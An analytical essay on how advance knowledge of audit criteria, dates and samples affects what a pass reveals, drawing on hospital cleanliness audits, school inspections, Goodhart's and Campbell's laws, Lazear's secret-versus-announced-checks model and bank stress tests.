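# Whether audits lose informativeness when the audited party knows the criteria

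## What does a checklist audit tell anyone, and what can be known of it in advance?

In an audit, someone checks an organisation or system against stated criteria and reports the result to others. Inspections, accreditation surveys and certifications are all audits in this sense. Schools, hospitals, banks and factories undergo them, and more recently so do developers of AI systems. The auditor usually publishes the criteria beforehand, and the organisation whose work is checked (the audited party) usually goes through them before the visit. Patients, parents and investors have to judge how much they can learn from a pass when the audited party knew what the auditor would look for.

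Hospital cleaning in England is a useful first example because every step from rule to result is public. NHS England's *National Standards of Healthcare Cleanliness 2025* (2025) divide the public health service's premises into six risk categories. Operating theatres and intensive care units are in the strictest category, which has a target score of 98 per cent and a weekly audit. An ordinary ward has a target of 95 per cent and a monthly audit. A separate annex, NHS England's *Appendix 2* (2025), lists the items auditors inspect and the condition each should be in. A commode passes if all its parts, including the underneath, are free of blood, bodily substances, dust, dirt, debris and spillages. Sinks must also be free of limescale, and their plugholes must be free from build-up.

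The auditor, normally an experienced member of the hospital's own staff, goes from room to room and marks each item 1 or 0. This takes some judgement, since an otherwise clean floor should still pass with one or two scuff marks. On a ward with more than ten rooms, the auditor can check half of them in one session. The score is the percentage of items that pass. In one of NHS England's worked examples, the auditor visits eight of a ward's fifteen higher-risk rooms and passes 310 of 320 items, or 96.9 per cent. The auditor also visits two of the ward's five lower-risk rooms, one of which would earn three stars by itself and the other only two stars. The audited rooms together score 94.8 per cent, above the combined target of 93, so the ward displays five stars near its entrance. It would have received four stars if it had missed the target by one to three points, and a ward that misses by ten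 or more points gets one. Fixing the faults afterwards does not change the stars, which stay up until the next full audit.

Staff take these ratings seriously. *More than 150 wards and departments handed five-star cleanliness rating*, a notice from UHNM, the trust that runs the Royal Stoke hospital, dates from the previous edition of the standards. It reports that 151 areas had five stars after five months, including Ward 109, which had risen from four. The senior sister credited the hard work of nurses, healthcare assistants and domestic staff. She may well be right, but a patient who sees only the rating has to work out what it means.

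### From the checked items to the rest of the work

Criteria are the published requirements against which an auditor judges. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) defines them more narrowly, as verifiable or observable conditions on which an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. Under that definition, a system must satisfy all the conditions together to comply. The cleaning audit is less strict. Sixteen of its 320 items can fail, and a failed commode affects the score no more than a failed mirror, although staff must fix each fault within hours. The *Hospital Audit Tool* (2017), an American infection control form from the SPICE programme at the University of North Carolina, depends instead on the pattern of answers. If the surveyor answers "no" to any of the first three questions, such as whether the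 hospital has designated an infection control officer, the form directs the surveyor to cite the hospital under a particular federal rule. The cleaning audit and the SPICE form are both checklist audits, because the result is a count or a pattern of criteria met and not met.

An audit is meant to reveal underlying quality, such as safe care, good teaching or a safe model, but its criteria cover only part of that quality. On a hospital ward, the auditor checks a list of items in some of the rooms, during one hour of one day, and only for what the eye can see. The auditor then infers the quality of the unchecked work from the checked items, so the verdict holds only as far as those items resemble the rest. NHS England also provides for a check in which someone watches whether cleaners use the right cloths and chemicals, but the result does not count towards the star rating.

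People who write and use checklists know about this gap. Ward (2025), in *Strengths and weaknesses of the checklist approach to auditing*, grants that a fixed list makes repeat audits comparable and keeps an auditor from forgetting things. But the list also makes risks missing from it harder to find, because it steers the auditor towards particular answers. Under the international standard for assurance work that Lam and colleagues cite, criteria should be complete as well as relevant, reliable, neutral and understandable. Completeness is presumably the hardest of these to meet. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) is the US federal agency that sets the conditions under which hospitals may treat publicly insured patients. When it began testing new inspection forms, its *Survey & Certification Focus on Patient Safety and Quality* (2011) stated, as a working assumption, that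 hospitals in full compliance would have fewer hospital-acquired conditions. The assumption may be sensible, but a clean inspection does not confirm it, because the inspection measures only compliance.

### How far a result should move a belief

Informativeness is how far an audit result should change a reader's belief about underlying quality. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio. For a result *r*, such as five stars or a fail:

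LR(*r*) = P(*r* | sound organisation) ÷ P(*r* | unsound organisation)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a sound organisation is to get this result than an unsound one. If the ratio is 1, the result gives no information about which kind it is. Under Bayes' rule, which *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* works through for medical tests, the odds after seeing the result equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. A rough scale in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* treats a ratio above 10 as a large and often conclusive shift, 5 to 10 as moderate, 2 to 5 as small and 1 to 2 as minimal. The same arithmetic works outside medicine. *Sense and sensibility*, for instance, applies it to the rules quality managers use to decide whether a process has really changed or is only fluctuating.

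Suppose 95 per cent of sound organisations pass an audit, as do 60 per cent of unsound ones. A sound organisation is then about 1.6 times as likely to pass as an unsound one, so a pass should take a reader who began at even odds to 61 per cent confidence that the organisation is sound. A sound organisation is only one eighth as likely to fail (5 per cent against 40), so a fail should take the same reader down to 11 per cent. A pass on an easy audit can therefore be nearly worthless as evidence, even though a fail is damning. Dividing organisations into sound and unsound is a simplification, and the numbers change with where the reader draws the line.

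The likelihood ratio for visual inspection of hospital surfaces can be calculated from real data. *Effectiveness of visual inspection compared with non-microbiologic methods to determine the thoroughness* (Snyder, Holyoak and colleagues, 2013) reports on 20 rooms in a Boston hospital that cleaners had finished after a patient left. Pairs of trained observers inspected surfaces that people often touch, such as bed rails and light switches, then swabbed them and grew the bacteria. Of the 209 surfaces with few or no bacteria, 126 (60 per cent) had looked clean, as had 39 (48 per cent) of the 81 contaminated ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.25. By culture, 72 per cent of all the surfaces were clean, so learning that a surface looked clean raises the probability that it was clean to 76 per cent. With so few rooms, the data do not firmly exclude a ratio of 1.

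The comparison is a little unfair to the observers. They failed surfaces for tape residue and moisture, which need not harbour bacteria, and they judged the whole surface while the swab covered a small patch of it. Visible dirt also matters to patients for its own sake. A ward score combines hundreds of visual checks, but this helps less than one might hope. If the Boston rates held everywhere, a ward with 90 per cent of its surfaces clean by culture would pass about 59 per cent of checks, and a ward with half of them clean would pass about 54 per cent. The rates clearly do not hold everywhere, because English wards could hardly reach 95 per cent if auditors there were as strict as the Boston observers. But the Boston cleaners did not know that anyone was studying their work, so preparation cannot explain the weak ratio. An audit can lose only the information it had, so anyone who blames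 advance knowledge for an uninformative pass needs some idea of how informative a pass would be without it.

### Telling organisations apart and making them better

People want two things from an audit. One is screening, which means telling good organisations from bad so that a patient can choose or a regulator can step in. The other is improvement. The prospect of a bad result deters neglect, and people who want to do well but do not know where to begin can use the checklist as a guide. The tension between these aims is hard to notice until the audit succeeds. Suppose that every ward in a hospital now cleans under its commodes because the checklist requires it, and every ward has five stars. Patients are better off, but they can no longer use the stars to choose between wards, because deterrence and guidance have brought every ward up to the same rating.

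American health regulators call such measures "topped out". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *HHVBP Measure removal factors*, which apply to a payment scheme for home-care agencies, CMS may drop a measure once performance is "so high and unvarying" that meaningful distinctions in improvement disappear. The test is partly statistical. For dialysis clinics, CMS's *Analysis of Topped Out Measures Finalized for the PY 2016 ESRD QIP* compares the spread of clinics' scores with their average. On three measures, including the use of catheters, the spread was a tenth of the average or less, which CMS takes as a sign that ranking clinics on them is not useful. Morning Consult's *Measuring Matters* reports that CMS removed 18 hospital measures on such grounds in a single rule of August 2014. Removing a measure may let performance fall, however, if the measure was what kept it high.

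Readers cannot tell from a table of perfect scores how the scores came about. If every ward complies, a reader has good reason to trust any of them, but that reason is that the audit regime exists and works, and a particular ward's five stars add nothing to it. If unsound organisations have learned to pass without becoming sound (gaming), the stars give no ground for trust. Even when compliance is real, it extends only to the criteria, so two wards with spotless commodes can differ a good deal in how often the nurses wash their hands.

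### Criteria, items, dates and samples

When someone objects that an organisation "knew the criteria", they may mean that it knew the general criteria, the exact items and thresholds, the date of the visit, or the sample of files, rooms or sites that the auditor would examine.

The audited party may know only a general criterion, or it may know the exact items and thresholds. Health Facilities Management's *Codes & Standards* reports that the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, recently replaced three lengthy requirements on inspecting, testing and maintaining medical equipment with a single sentence: "The hospital maintains essential equipment in safe operating condition." A hospital that knows only this sentence has little choice but to look after its equipment. The cleaning list, by contrast, gives exact items, such as plugholes, and a threshold of 95 per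 cent. The forms that American hospital surveyors fill in for infection control, discharge planning and quality improvement are also specific, and they have been public since CMS's *Public Release of Three Hospital Surveyor Worksheets* (2014). A manager who has the forms can work through the questions and put off everything else.

The date is independent of both. American hospitals could study the draft infection-control form, but the trade report *Unannounced CMS infection control inspections go nationwide in 2012* shows that they did not know when a surveyor would come with it. In England the schools inspectorate, Ofsted, publishes its standards in full and normally gives notice of a visit by telephone. Its *School inspection operating guide for inspectors* schedules the call for between 9.30 and 10am on a designated day, and also provides for inspections without notice. An organisation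 that knows the date can tidy up for the visit, whatever state it is in for the rest of the year.

Staff can predict an audit's sample even when nobody announces it. NHS England tells auditors to vary the days and times of their visits at random, but also that if they audit half of a ward in one session, they must audit the other half in the next. This rule is sensible for coverage, but it means that a supervisor who watched the auditor go through ten rooms in March can name the ten for April. So the staff of an English ward know the general criteria, the items, the threshold and the month of the audit, though not the day, and can often work out the sample.

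Many disputes about auditing fail to distinguish these kinds of advance knowledge. Someone who defends publishing the standards may agree entirely with someone who objects to announcing visits. The evidence for each kind also differs, so a finding about surprise visits does not settle whether a regulator should release its scoring form.

### Why auditors publish their criteria

Most auditors publish their criteria, for reasons that have little to do with measurement. One reason is to give fair warning. Ofsted's *Inspection materials updated ahead of September 2026* appeared in June of that year, but inspectors were to keep using the old versions until September so that schools had time to read the new ones. Canada's Auditor General goes further and seeks consent. The Auditor General told a parliamentary committee that the office sends its criteria to all the departments involved, and that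 they agree to them at the start of every audit (openparliament.ca).

Legal certainty is a related reason to publish audit criteria. A surveyor who cites a hospital must name the rule it broke, and the hospital must be able to read any rule it can be penalised for breaking. Firms working under private contracts need the same access. NHS England wants hospitals to write the cleaning standards and the audit process into their agreements with cleaning firms, and no firm could price or dispute a standard it was not allowed to see. Publication also helps readers interpret a pass, because they can see what the auditor checked. Lam and colleagues want standardised, publicly accessible criteria in every algorithm audit for this reason.

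Checklists also serve as guidance, the use regulators mention most readily. CMS's *Long Term Care (LTC) Infection Control Worksheet* (2019) offers nursing homes a self-assessment tool and calls it a "roadmap" to a better infection-control programme. CMS also encouraged every hospital to assess itself with the hospital forms when it piloted them in 2012. Dahl, who spoke for those forms in the trade article *New survey tools for patient safety CoPs*, hoped that hospitals would understand them and use them internally, and added, "It will help them do well in future surveys." Her remark could mean that hospitals would do well because their infection control had improved or because their staff had practised on the form.

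## How does preparing for an audit change what a pass means?

A hospital can improve its chance of passing by controlling infections better or by practising on the audit form, but a patient should not interpret the two passes the same way. Preparation lowers the likelihood ratio of a pass, making it weaker evidence that the organisation is sound, whenever it raises the pass rate of unsound organisations by a larger proportion than that of sound ones.

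Whether staff meant to influence inspectors matters less to what a pass means than one might expect. *Side effects of school inspection*, by Ehren, Jones and Perryman, reviews 49 studies, 33 of them from England, and sorts schools' responses partly by this intent. A teacher who falsifies a lesson plan does so deliberately, but a school can gradually start teaching whatever inspectors ask about without anyone deciding to mislead them. The distinction helps parents decide whom to blame, but to judge how good a school is from its pass, they need to know how often bad schools now pass.

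### What organisations do once they know the criteria

A ward that never cleaned under its commodes may start doing so because the checklist mentions them. If that was its only failing, it is now sound and passes as often as other sound wards. Real improvement of this kind need not change the pass rates of sound and unsound wards, so the ratio between those rates holds. A pass is still more reassuring than before, because more wards are sound. Practice can also raise the ratio slightly if it stops sound organisations from failing for trivial reasons. Ehren and colleagues report a similar effect in school tests, where pupils who know the format stop losing marks by misunderstanding the question. Partial improvement lowers the ratio, because a bad ward that becomes mediocre passes more often but is still unsound by the reader's standard, even though its patients are better off.

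The extra effort often takes time away from other work. A head teacher who expects inspectors to look at mathematics and literacy can move teaching hours to those subjects from others, a shift called narrowing. The inspectors' findings about mathematics are still true, and the ratio holds for a parent who cares only about mathematics. It falls for a parent who uses the verdict to judge the whole school, because a school can now pass while neglecting much of what it teaches. *When university metrics backfire*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, warns that research assessment may lead academics to plan around journal rankings and avoid riskier questions. *Goodhart’s Law needs an addendum*, a review of a book by Shore and Wright, criticises funding systems for pushing all universities towards the same narrow set of rewarded activities. But pupils gain from narrowing if the checked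 subject matters more than the one it displaces, which is why Ehren and colleagues class such shifts of teaching time as ambiguous.

Staging takes less effort, since the organisation has to meet the criteria only while the auditor is looking. English teachers in the studies that Ehren and colleagues reviewed prepared their lessons more heavily during an inspection and chose "safer", teacher-led ones to keep control of the class. Banks have done something similar with their accounts. After a banking crisis in 1890, the British finance minister required London's joint stock banks to publish monthly reports. Goodhart (1997), an economist who compiled these and other records into usable series, recalls in *Whither Now?* that the banks' figures were in some respects "heavily window-dressed". Staging can help unsound organisations much more than sound ones, most of which would pass anyway, so the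 ratio falls towards 1. How far it falls depends on what the criteria require, since training a ward's nurses takes far longer than cleaning the ward.

An organisation can also move its doubtful work to where auditors seldom look. Some procurement officers have done this by avoiding the purchasing procedures that auditors check most heavily. An auditor may then be right about every purchase they examine, but the ratio still falls for a reader who wants to know whether the whole office buys honestly, because a dishonest office can now pass while its worst purchases go unexamined.

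When an audit relies on figures that the audited party supplies, staff can pick favourable definitions or data. Ehren and colleagues give the example of schools that keep weak pupils out of an exam because their marks would lower the average. The marks these schools report are still real. The ratio usually falls, but the size of the fall is hard to estimate because it depends on how much room the rules leave and who uses it. If every school left out the same share of weak pupils, all the averages would be too high, but parents could still use them to compare schools. The comparison would mislead parents if only the worst schools did it.

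Falsification needs less ingenuity. A teacher can correct pupils' answer sheets before anyone marks them, and a manager can sign for checks that nobody made. Ehren and colleagues cite an American study in which Jacob and Levitt found cheating in 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. If unsound organisations falsify more readily than sound ones, the ratio falls, in principle even below 1. If sound organisations work honestly and pass 90 per cent of the time, while every unsound one invents its records and always passes, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.9, and a pass is a slight reason for doubt. Real audits are unlikely to reach this point, but an experienced reader can reasonably distrust a flawless set of records.

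### An illustration with 100 organisations

In a hypothetical group of 100 organisations, 60 are sound. Before anyone prepares, sound organisations pass the audit 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 30 per cent. The auditor then publishes the criteria. In one scenario, all the organisations rehearse for the visit, and the pass rate rises to 98 per cent for sound organisations and 85 per cent for unsound ones, although nobody's underlying quality has changed. In another, 20 of the 40 unsound organisations use the criteria to become sound. Sound organisations then pass 98 per cent of the time, and the remaining unsound ones still pass 30 per cent of the time.

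| | Unprepared | Staging | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound organisations | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Organisations that pass | 66 | about 93 | about 84 |
| Passing organisations that are sound | 82% | 63% | 93% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 3 | 1.15 | 3.3 |
| Failing organisations that are unsound | 82% | 83% | 90% |

If the preparation is only staging, a reader learns almost nothing from a pass. Knowing that 60 of the 100 were sound, the reader would already be 60 per cent confident in any one of them, and a pass raises that to 63 per cent. If the preparation brings real improvement, the reader starts at 80 per cent and a pass raises that to 93 per cent.

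The pass rate rises in both versions, so a rise alone cannot distinguish improvement from gaming. Staging produces the larger jump here, from 66 to 93, only because the illustration assumes it is so effective. If rehearsal raised the unsound organisations' pass rate to 64 per cent instead of 85, about 84 organisations would pass, as with real improvement. Only 70 per cent of them would be sound, compared with 93 per cent after real improvement. A regulator's report that passes have risen from 66 to 84 is therefore not evidence that the work is better, and neither is a hospital ward's move from four stars to five.

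Preparation reduces the reliability of a fail much less than that of a pass. When everyone stages, about seven organisations still fail and six of those are unsound, so a regulator who steps in after a fail is right about as often as before. But the regulator now finds only six of the 40 unsound organisations, compared with 28 when organisations did not prepare.

In this example, a fail is still informative only because the sound organisations rehearsed too. If they had not rehearsed and had kept passing 90 per cent of the time, while the unsound ones raised their pass rate to 85 per cent by staging, six sound and six unsound organisations would have failed. A reader could then only guess which of the failed organisations were unsound. Once unsound organisations stage, a sound one that declines to prepare risks a fail that looks just like theirs. This gives honest organisations a reason to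 spend time on rehearsal even when it does nothing for their work.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

People who discuss this problem usually cite Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Goodhart did not write that sentence, and his own point was narrower.

Around 1970 Goodhart was working at the Bank of England, where he helped to estimate how much money people would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. The Bank used his results as one argument for dropping its direct limits on lending and using interest rates to control the growth of money, a change it made in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes deposits that earn interest. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a paper he gave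 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, describes the experience of running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". The Reserve Bank lists the paper as containing the first reference to Goodhart's law.

Goodhart's law is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a blog on central banking, Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The observation was a good one, though. The oil shock and property crash of the early 1970s might have upset any forecast, but narrow money in Britain, which the Bank of England had not chosen as its main measure, still behaved as predicted. In most developed countries, the measure that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen. Goodhart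 thinks a large part of the explanation was the change of rules, which made banks compete so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. He does not accuse the banks of dressing up the figures, and on his account a measure can lose its meaning without anyone trying to make it look good.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, came closer to the audit case in the same decade. In the 1976 version of Campbell's law, quoted by Ehren and colleagues, he argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law covers only the failure of the measure, whereas Campbell's also covers harm to the work being measured.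 His example of American police forces under pressure to solve more crimes involves both. Officers could raise the share of crimes solved by not recording complaints until they had solved them. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, including, one researcher believed, some he had not committed. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and thought some indicators, such as the cost-of-living index, had stayed relatively free of distortion.

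The most quoted version of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. Strathern was rewording "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", from Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996). In her next sentence, which is less well known but also reproduced in the blog post *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, she observes that the more people come to expect a good examination result, the less that result helps to tell one student from another. American health regulators call this topping out, and it would happen even if every student had learned more. Strathern's version of the law therefore covers a loss of information that involves no gaming.

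Strathern's larger complaint is about what auditors chose to examine. The official assessments of university teaching focused more on how departments organised their courses and exams than on what students knew at the end. The separate assessment of research did rate what scholars produced, but it also gave weight to a good "research culture", which she compares to giving candidates marks for bringing pencils to an exam. According to the essay's abstract, audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". In *The Tyranny of Transparency*, Strathern (2000) goes further and remarks that everyone knows such exercises really test how easily an activity lends itself to auditing. If she is right, a department can get better at being audited while its teaching stays the same. But this is an anthropologist's comment on a culture she worked in, and it does not establish how often good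 and bad departments passed.

### How far the laws apply to audits

A pass is useful because, among organisations that have not prepared for the audit, those that pass are more likely to be sound. This is a statistical regularity of the kind Goodhart described, and an organisation whose income or licence depends on the verdict has a reason to break it. Goodhart connects his law with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. For the same reason, pass rates from before an auditor published the criteria are a poor guide to pass rates afterwards.

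But unlike a money statistic, an audit has a human judge. An inspector who suspects that a lesson is a performance can ask the pupils what they did last week, or walk into the room next door. Campbell described a case in Texarkana in which private contractors, whose pay depended on pupils' test gains, taught the answers to questions that were going to be on the test, and an outside evaluator found out. A judge can also be too lenient. Goodhart points out that authorities who have set a target often want to show that people are meeting it, and may hold back when they see someone manipulating the outcome. A regulator who has promised the public better hospitals has the same motive to hold back when an inspector doubts a pass.

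Most audits also involve a visit and end in a verdict. A one-day visit makes staging much easier, though the London banks managed to dress up their monthly reports without one. The verdict gives an organisation just below the pass mark a strong reason to prepare, while one far above it has little to gain. Schools similarly concentrate teaching on pupils close to a cut-off score, a practice that Ehren and colleagues call educational triage.

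The most important difference is that people may want what the criteria require for its own sake. The Bank of England watched the money supply because it hoped to control inflation, and had no other use for a particular rate of growth. Patients want clean commodes, and they get them even if the ward cleans only to earn its stars, as long as it keeps cleaning. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *A New Morality of Attainment*, argues that Goodhart's law is false as a general statement because hand-washing still goes with less disease even though governments have made food workers do it.

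The correlation survives in Smith's example because washing hands prevents infection, regardless of who orders it or why. Other criteria are only signs of quality. Well-run schools may tend to have a formal system for evaluating themselves, but Ehren and colleagues describe schools that introduce one to score well on the inspectors' quality indicators. These schools acquire the system without the good management that used to go with it. Goodhart's law should weaken criteria like this the most.

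### Testing for lost information

To tell whether a particular audit has become less informative, we need a held-out check, which is a second measure of the same quality that the audited party could not specifically prepare for. Neither the pass rate nor a general law is enough. In the Boston hospital rooms, bacterial cultures were the held-out check for visual inspection. The best test is to compare audit results with a held-out check both before and after the criteria became known. Researchers who study school tests make a similar comparison to detect score inflation, which means gains on one test that do not carry over to another test of the same subject.

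Suppose that the sound organisations among the 100 pass the held-out check 90 per cent of the time and the unsound ones 30 per cent, the same rates as in the audit before anyone prepared. Then 66 of the 100 pass the held-out check at the start. If organisations only stage for the audit, audit passes rise to 93 but held-out passes stay at 66. If 20 unsound organisations become sound, held-out passes rise to 78. A rise in audit passes without a rise in held-out passes is therefore a sign of gaming.

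A reader choosing between organisations also needs to compare those that passed the audit with the whole group. If luck in the audit is unrelated to luck in the held-out check, then before preparation 79 per cent of the organisations that passed the audit also pass the held-out check, 13 points better than the 66 per cent for all 100. After staging, the advantage is only 2 points. Real improvement also shrinks it, to about 8 points, because fewer unsound organisations are left for the audit to screen out. A smaller advantage is therefore proof of gaming only if the held-out results have also failed to rise.

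The earlier measurement matters because an audit may have been weak from the start, as visual inspection was in Boston. Often nobody took one, but researchers can then look for a related measure that covers the same years and was never a target, like Goodhart's narrow money. They still have to consider whether it measures the same quality. If a hospital's cleaning scores rise while its infection rates stay flat, the staff may have staged the audits, or they may have honestly cleaned places that have little to do with infection.

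A held-out check is also no longer held out once people reward organisations for doing well on it. Campbell noticed that the public in Chicago distrusted the voting figures, despite elaborate precautions against fraud, but widely trusted the census, which had few. He thought the public was right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, whereas nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

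## When does theory say the criteria should be published, and when kept secret?

If organisations prepare only for what they expect an auditor to check, keeping the criteria secret can help. Economists have worked out when it does, and under some conditions secrecy leads organisations to do less of what the auditor wants than they would if they knew the criteria.

### Secret checks and announced checks

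*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) begins with a city that has very few traffic police and must decide whether to tell drivers where they are. If the city keeps the locations secret, drivers may think the risk of a fine is so small that they speed everywhere. If it announces them, drivers at least slow down in those places. Tax inspectors and examiners face the same choice, as does any auditor who doesn't have time to check every requirement.

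Suppose a hospital can read all 100 requirements it must meet, and an auditor has time to check 20. The hospital pays a penalty of 10 for each failure the auditor finds. If the auditor picks the 20 at random and keeps the selection secret, each requirement has a 20% chance of being checked, so the expected penalty for ignoring it is 10 × 20/100 = 2. A hospital that cares only about cost will meet a requirement if doing so costs less than 2. If every requirement costs the same to meet, the hospital will meet all of them or none.

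If the auditor names the 20 in advance, the hospital faces a certain penalty of 10 for each one it ignores and no penalty for ignoring any of the other 80. It then meets exactly those 20, provided meeting each one costs less than 10.

| Cost of meeting one requirement | Requirements met, secret checks | Requirements met, announced checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |
| More than 10 | 0 | 0 |

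In general, let *V* be the cost of meeting a requirement, *K* the penalty, *G* the number of checks and *Z* the number of requirements. Announcing the checks produces more compliance when

*KG/Z* < *V* < *K*

Secrecy produces more when the cost, *V*, is below the expected penalty, *KG/Z*. If secrecy fails at a cost of 3, the auditor can make it work by raising the expected penalty to 3, either by making 30 checks instead of 20 or by increasing the penalty from 10 to 15.

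Because the auditor hides only the sample, the legal objection to secret rules does not apply to Lazear's kind of secrecy.

The auditor can also choose a policy between full disclosure and secrecy. If meeting each requirement costs the hospital 3, the auditor could announce that the 20 checks will come from a named list of 66 requirements. The expected penalty for missing any one of them is then 10 × 20/66, or just over 3, so the hospital meets all 66. Lazear gives the real example of the California Highway Patrol, which announced before the July 4 weekend of 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers along the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and the Nevada border. Drivers did not know where on that stretch the patrols would be.

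Such a pool is not always best, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. Lazear gives the example of an exam with ten questions on a syllabus of 100 items, where the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.5 and the effort of learning an item ranges from 0 to 1 on the same scale. When most items are hard, his figures imply that a student who knows the questions learns 2.5 items on average, while a student who doesn't know them learns 0.25. When most items are easy, the student learns 7.5 items with the questions and 9.75 without them. In both cases, the result with a pool falls between the two.

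Lazear concludes that people who find it hard to comply need exact lists of what will be checked, while people who find it easy do better with unpredictable checks. Schools already do roughly this when they give young children the ten words for Friday's spelling test but may tell graduate students only the general subject of an exam. By the same reasoning, a regulator might give a struggling hospital a short, exact list and sample from the whole standard at a strong one.

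### More compliance and less information

Lazear studies how people behave and says in a footnote that he leaves aside what a test reveals. An auditor who wants both compliance and information may have to choose between them.

Suppose that ten of 100 hospitals would meet all 100 requirements even if nobody checked, while at the other 90 each requirement costs 3 to meet. With 20 secret checks, the ten pass everything and the 90 fail everything. Readers can tell exactly which hospitals are good, but the average hospital meets only ten requirements. If the auditor announces the checks, the 90 meet those 20 requirements and the average rises to 28. Every hospital now passes, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1 and the audit no longer helps patients choose a hospital.

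The result depends on compliance being expensive for the 90 hospitals. If it cost them 1 instead of 3, secret checks would lead all 100 hospitals to meet the full standard, so all of them would pass here too.

### Predictable and unpredictable visits

The same model also applies to the timing of visits. Lazear imagines a head teacher who can sit in on only some of a teacher's lessons, and treats each minute of teaching as an item the head may check. Announcing the time of the visit is then the same as announcing the exam questions.

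Suppose a school is open 200 days a year and an inspector comes on one of them. If the school knows the date, it has a reason to perform well on that day only. If the inspector comes unannounced, each day has a 1 in 200 chance of a visit, so a school that cares only about the penalty will neglect its work unless the penalty outweighs the effort of 200 days of good work. A rare surprise visit may therefore do little to change behaviour, but it can still be informative, because the inspector sees the school on an ordinary day and catches it if it is neglecting its work.

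This calculation treats the days as separate, so it understates the effect of surprise. An inspector can read records from other days, and a school cannot train its teachers for a single morning.

The choice also arises for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a predictable schedule may give developers time to curate documents or influence how staff behave. It compares scheduled reviews with unannounced spot checks, reviews at the developer's discretion and reviews that follow a specified event. Event-based reviews give the developer some warning, because it has to notify the evaluators when the event occurs and so knows before they do that a review may follow. The proposal allows combinations, such as regular reviews with extra ones when risks change.

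### Hiding the scoring model from banks

In a stress test, a bank regulator estimates how much a bank would lose in a crisis, and the bank passes if it would have enough capital left. The bank knows the test is coming and broadly what it is for, but the regulator can hide the model it uses to forecast losses from the bank's portfolio. Daniel Tarullo, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, argued in 2016 that full disclosure "would permit firms to game the system". Banks complained that if the model was secret, they could do their best to prepare and still have an unexpected and costly failure.

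*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) presents a model in which either publishing the criteria or keeping them secret can be the better policy. A bank chooses between a safe asset, which always passes, and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, but the regulator's model gives only a rough estimate, and the asset passes if this estimate is above a threshold. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but the public benefits from it only if it would perform well enough in a crisis. A bank that fails must replace the risky asset with the safe one and bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

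If the regulator reveals the estimate beforehand, the bank buys the risky asset whenever it will pass, however badly the bank expects it to do. This is gaming. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to take a chance. Let *p* be the chance of passing, *u* the bank's gain if it passes and *c* its cost if it fails. The bank buys the risky asset only if

*pu* − (1 − *p*)*c* ≥ 0

A better asset is more likely to pass, so the bank now uses its own knowledge when deciding what to buy. But if the consequences of failing are bad enough, the bank will also avoid risky assets that the public would have wanted it to hold, such as loans to sound but unusual businesses. There is some evidence that banks react this way. Leitner and Williams cite work by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino suggesting that uncertainty about a mortgage rule led banks to lend less.

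The answer depends heavily on how much the bank loses if its asset fails, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a sound risky asset passes 90 per cent of the time and an unsound one 60 per cent, and that passing is worth 1 to the bank.

| Bank's cost of failing | What the bank learns beforehand | Sound assets that get through | Unsound assets that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Whether it will pass | 90% | 60% |
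| 1 | Nothing | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | Nothing | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |

At a cost of 1, secrecy doesn't change which assets get through, because the bank expects to gain from buying even an unsound one (0.6 − 0.4). At a cost of 4, the bank buys only sound assets. At a cost of 10, it expects to lose even on sound assets (0.9 − 1.0), so it buys nothing and the public loses investment it would have wanted.

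When secrecy works, a pass is far more informative. Under full disclosure, a risky asset's pass tells a reader only what the regulator's rough model predicted, and the likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. Under secrecy with a cost of 4, the reader also learns that a better-informed bank was willing to bet on the asset. No unsound asset passes in that case, so a pass shows that the asset is sound.

The regulator can deal with excessive caution by making the test easier. Leitner and Williams show that complete secrecy always beats complete disclosure if the regulator can set the threshold freely. But regulators often lack this freedom. They may have to apply the same threshold to banks that care a lot about failing the test and banks that care little, and no single threshold suits both. If the banks differ enough, revealing the model can be better than hiding it.

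Partial disclosure can do better than either full disclosure or secrecy. Suppose again that failing costs the bank 1, so that secrecy alone does not deter it. Suppose also that a sound asset passes 90% of the time and gets a very high estimate 60% of the time, while an unsound asset passes 60% of the time and gets a very high estimate 30% of the time. The regulator could keep the model secret and pass only very high estimates. Banks would then avoid unsound assets, but a third of the sound assets that used to pass would fail.

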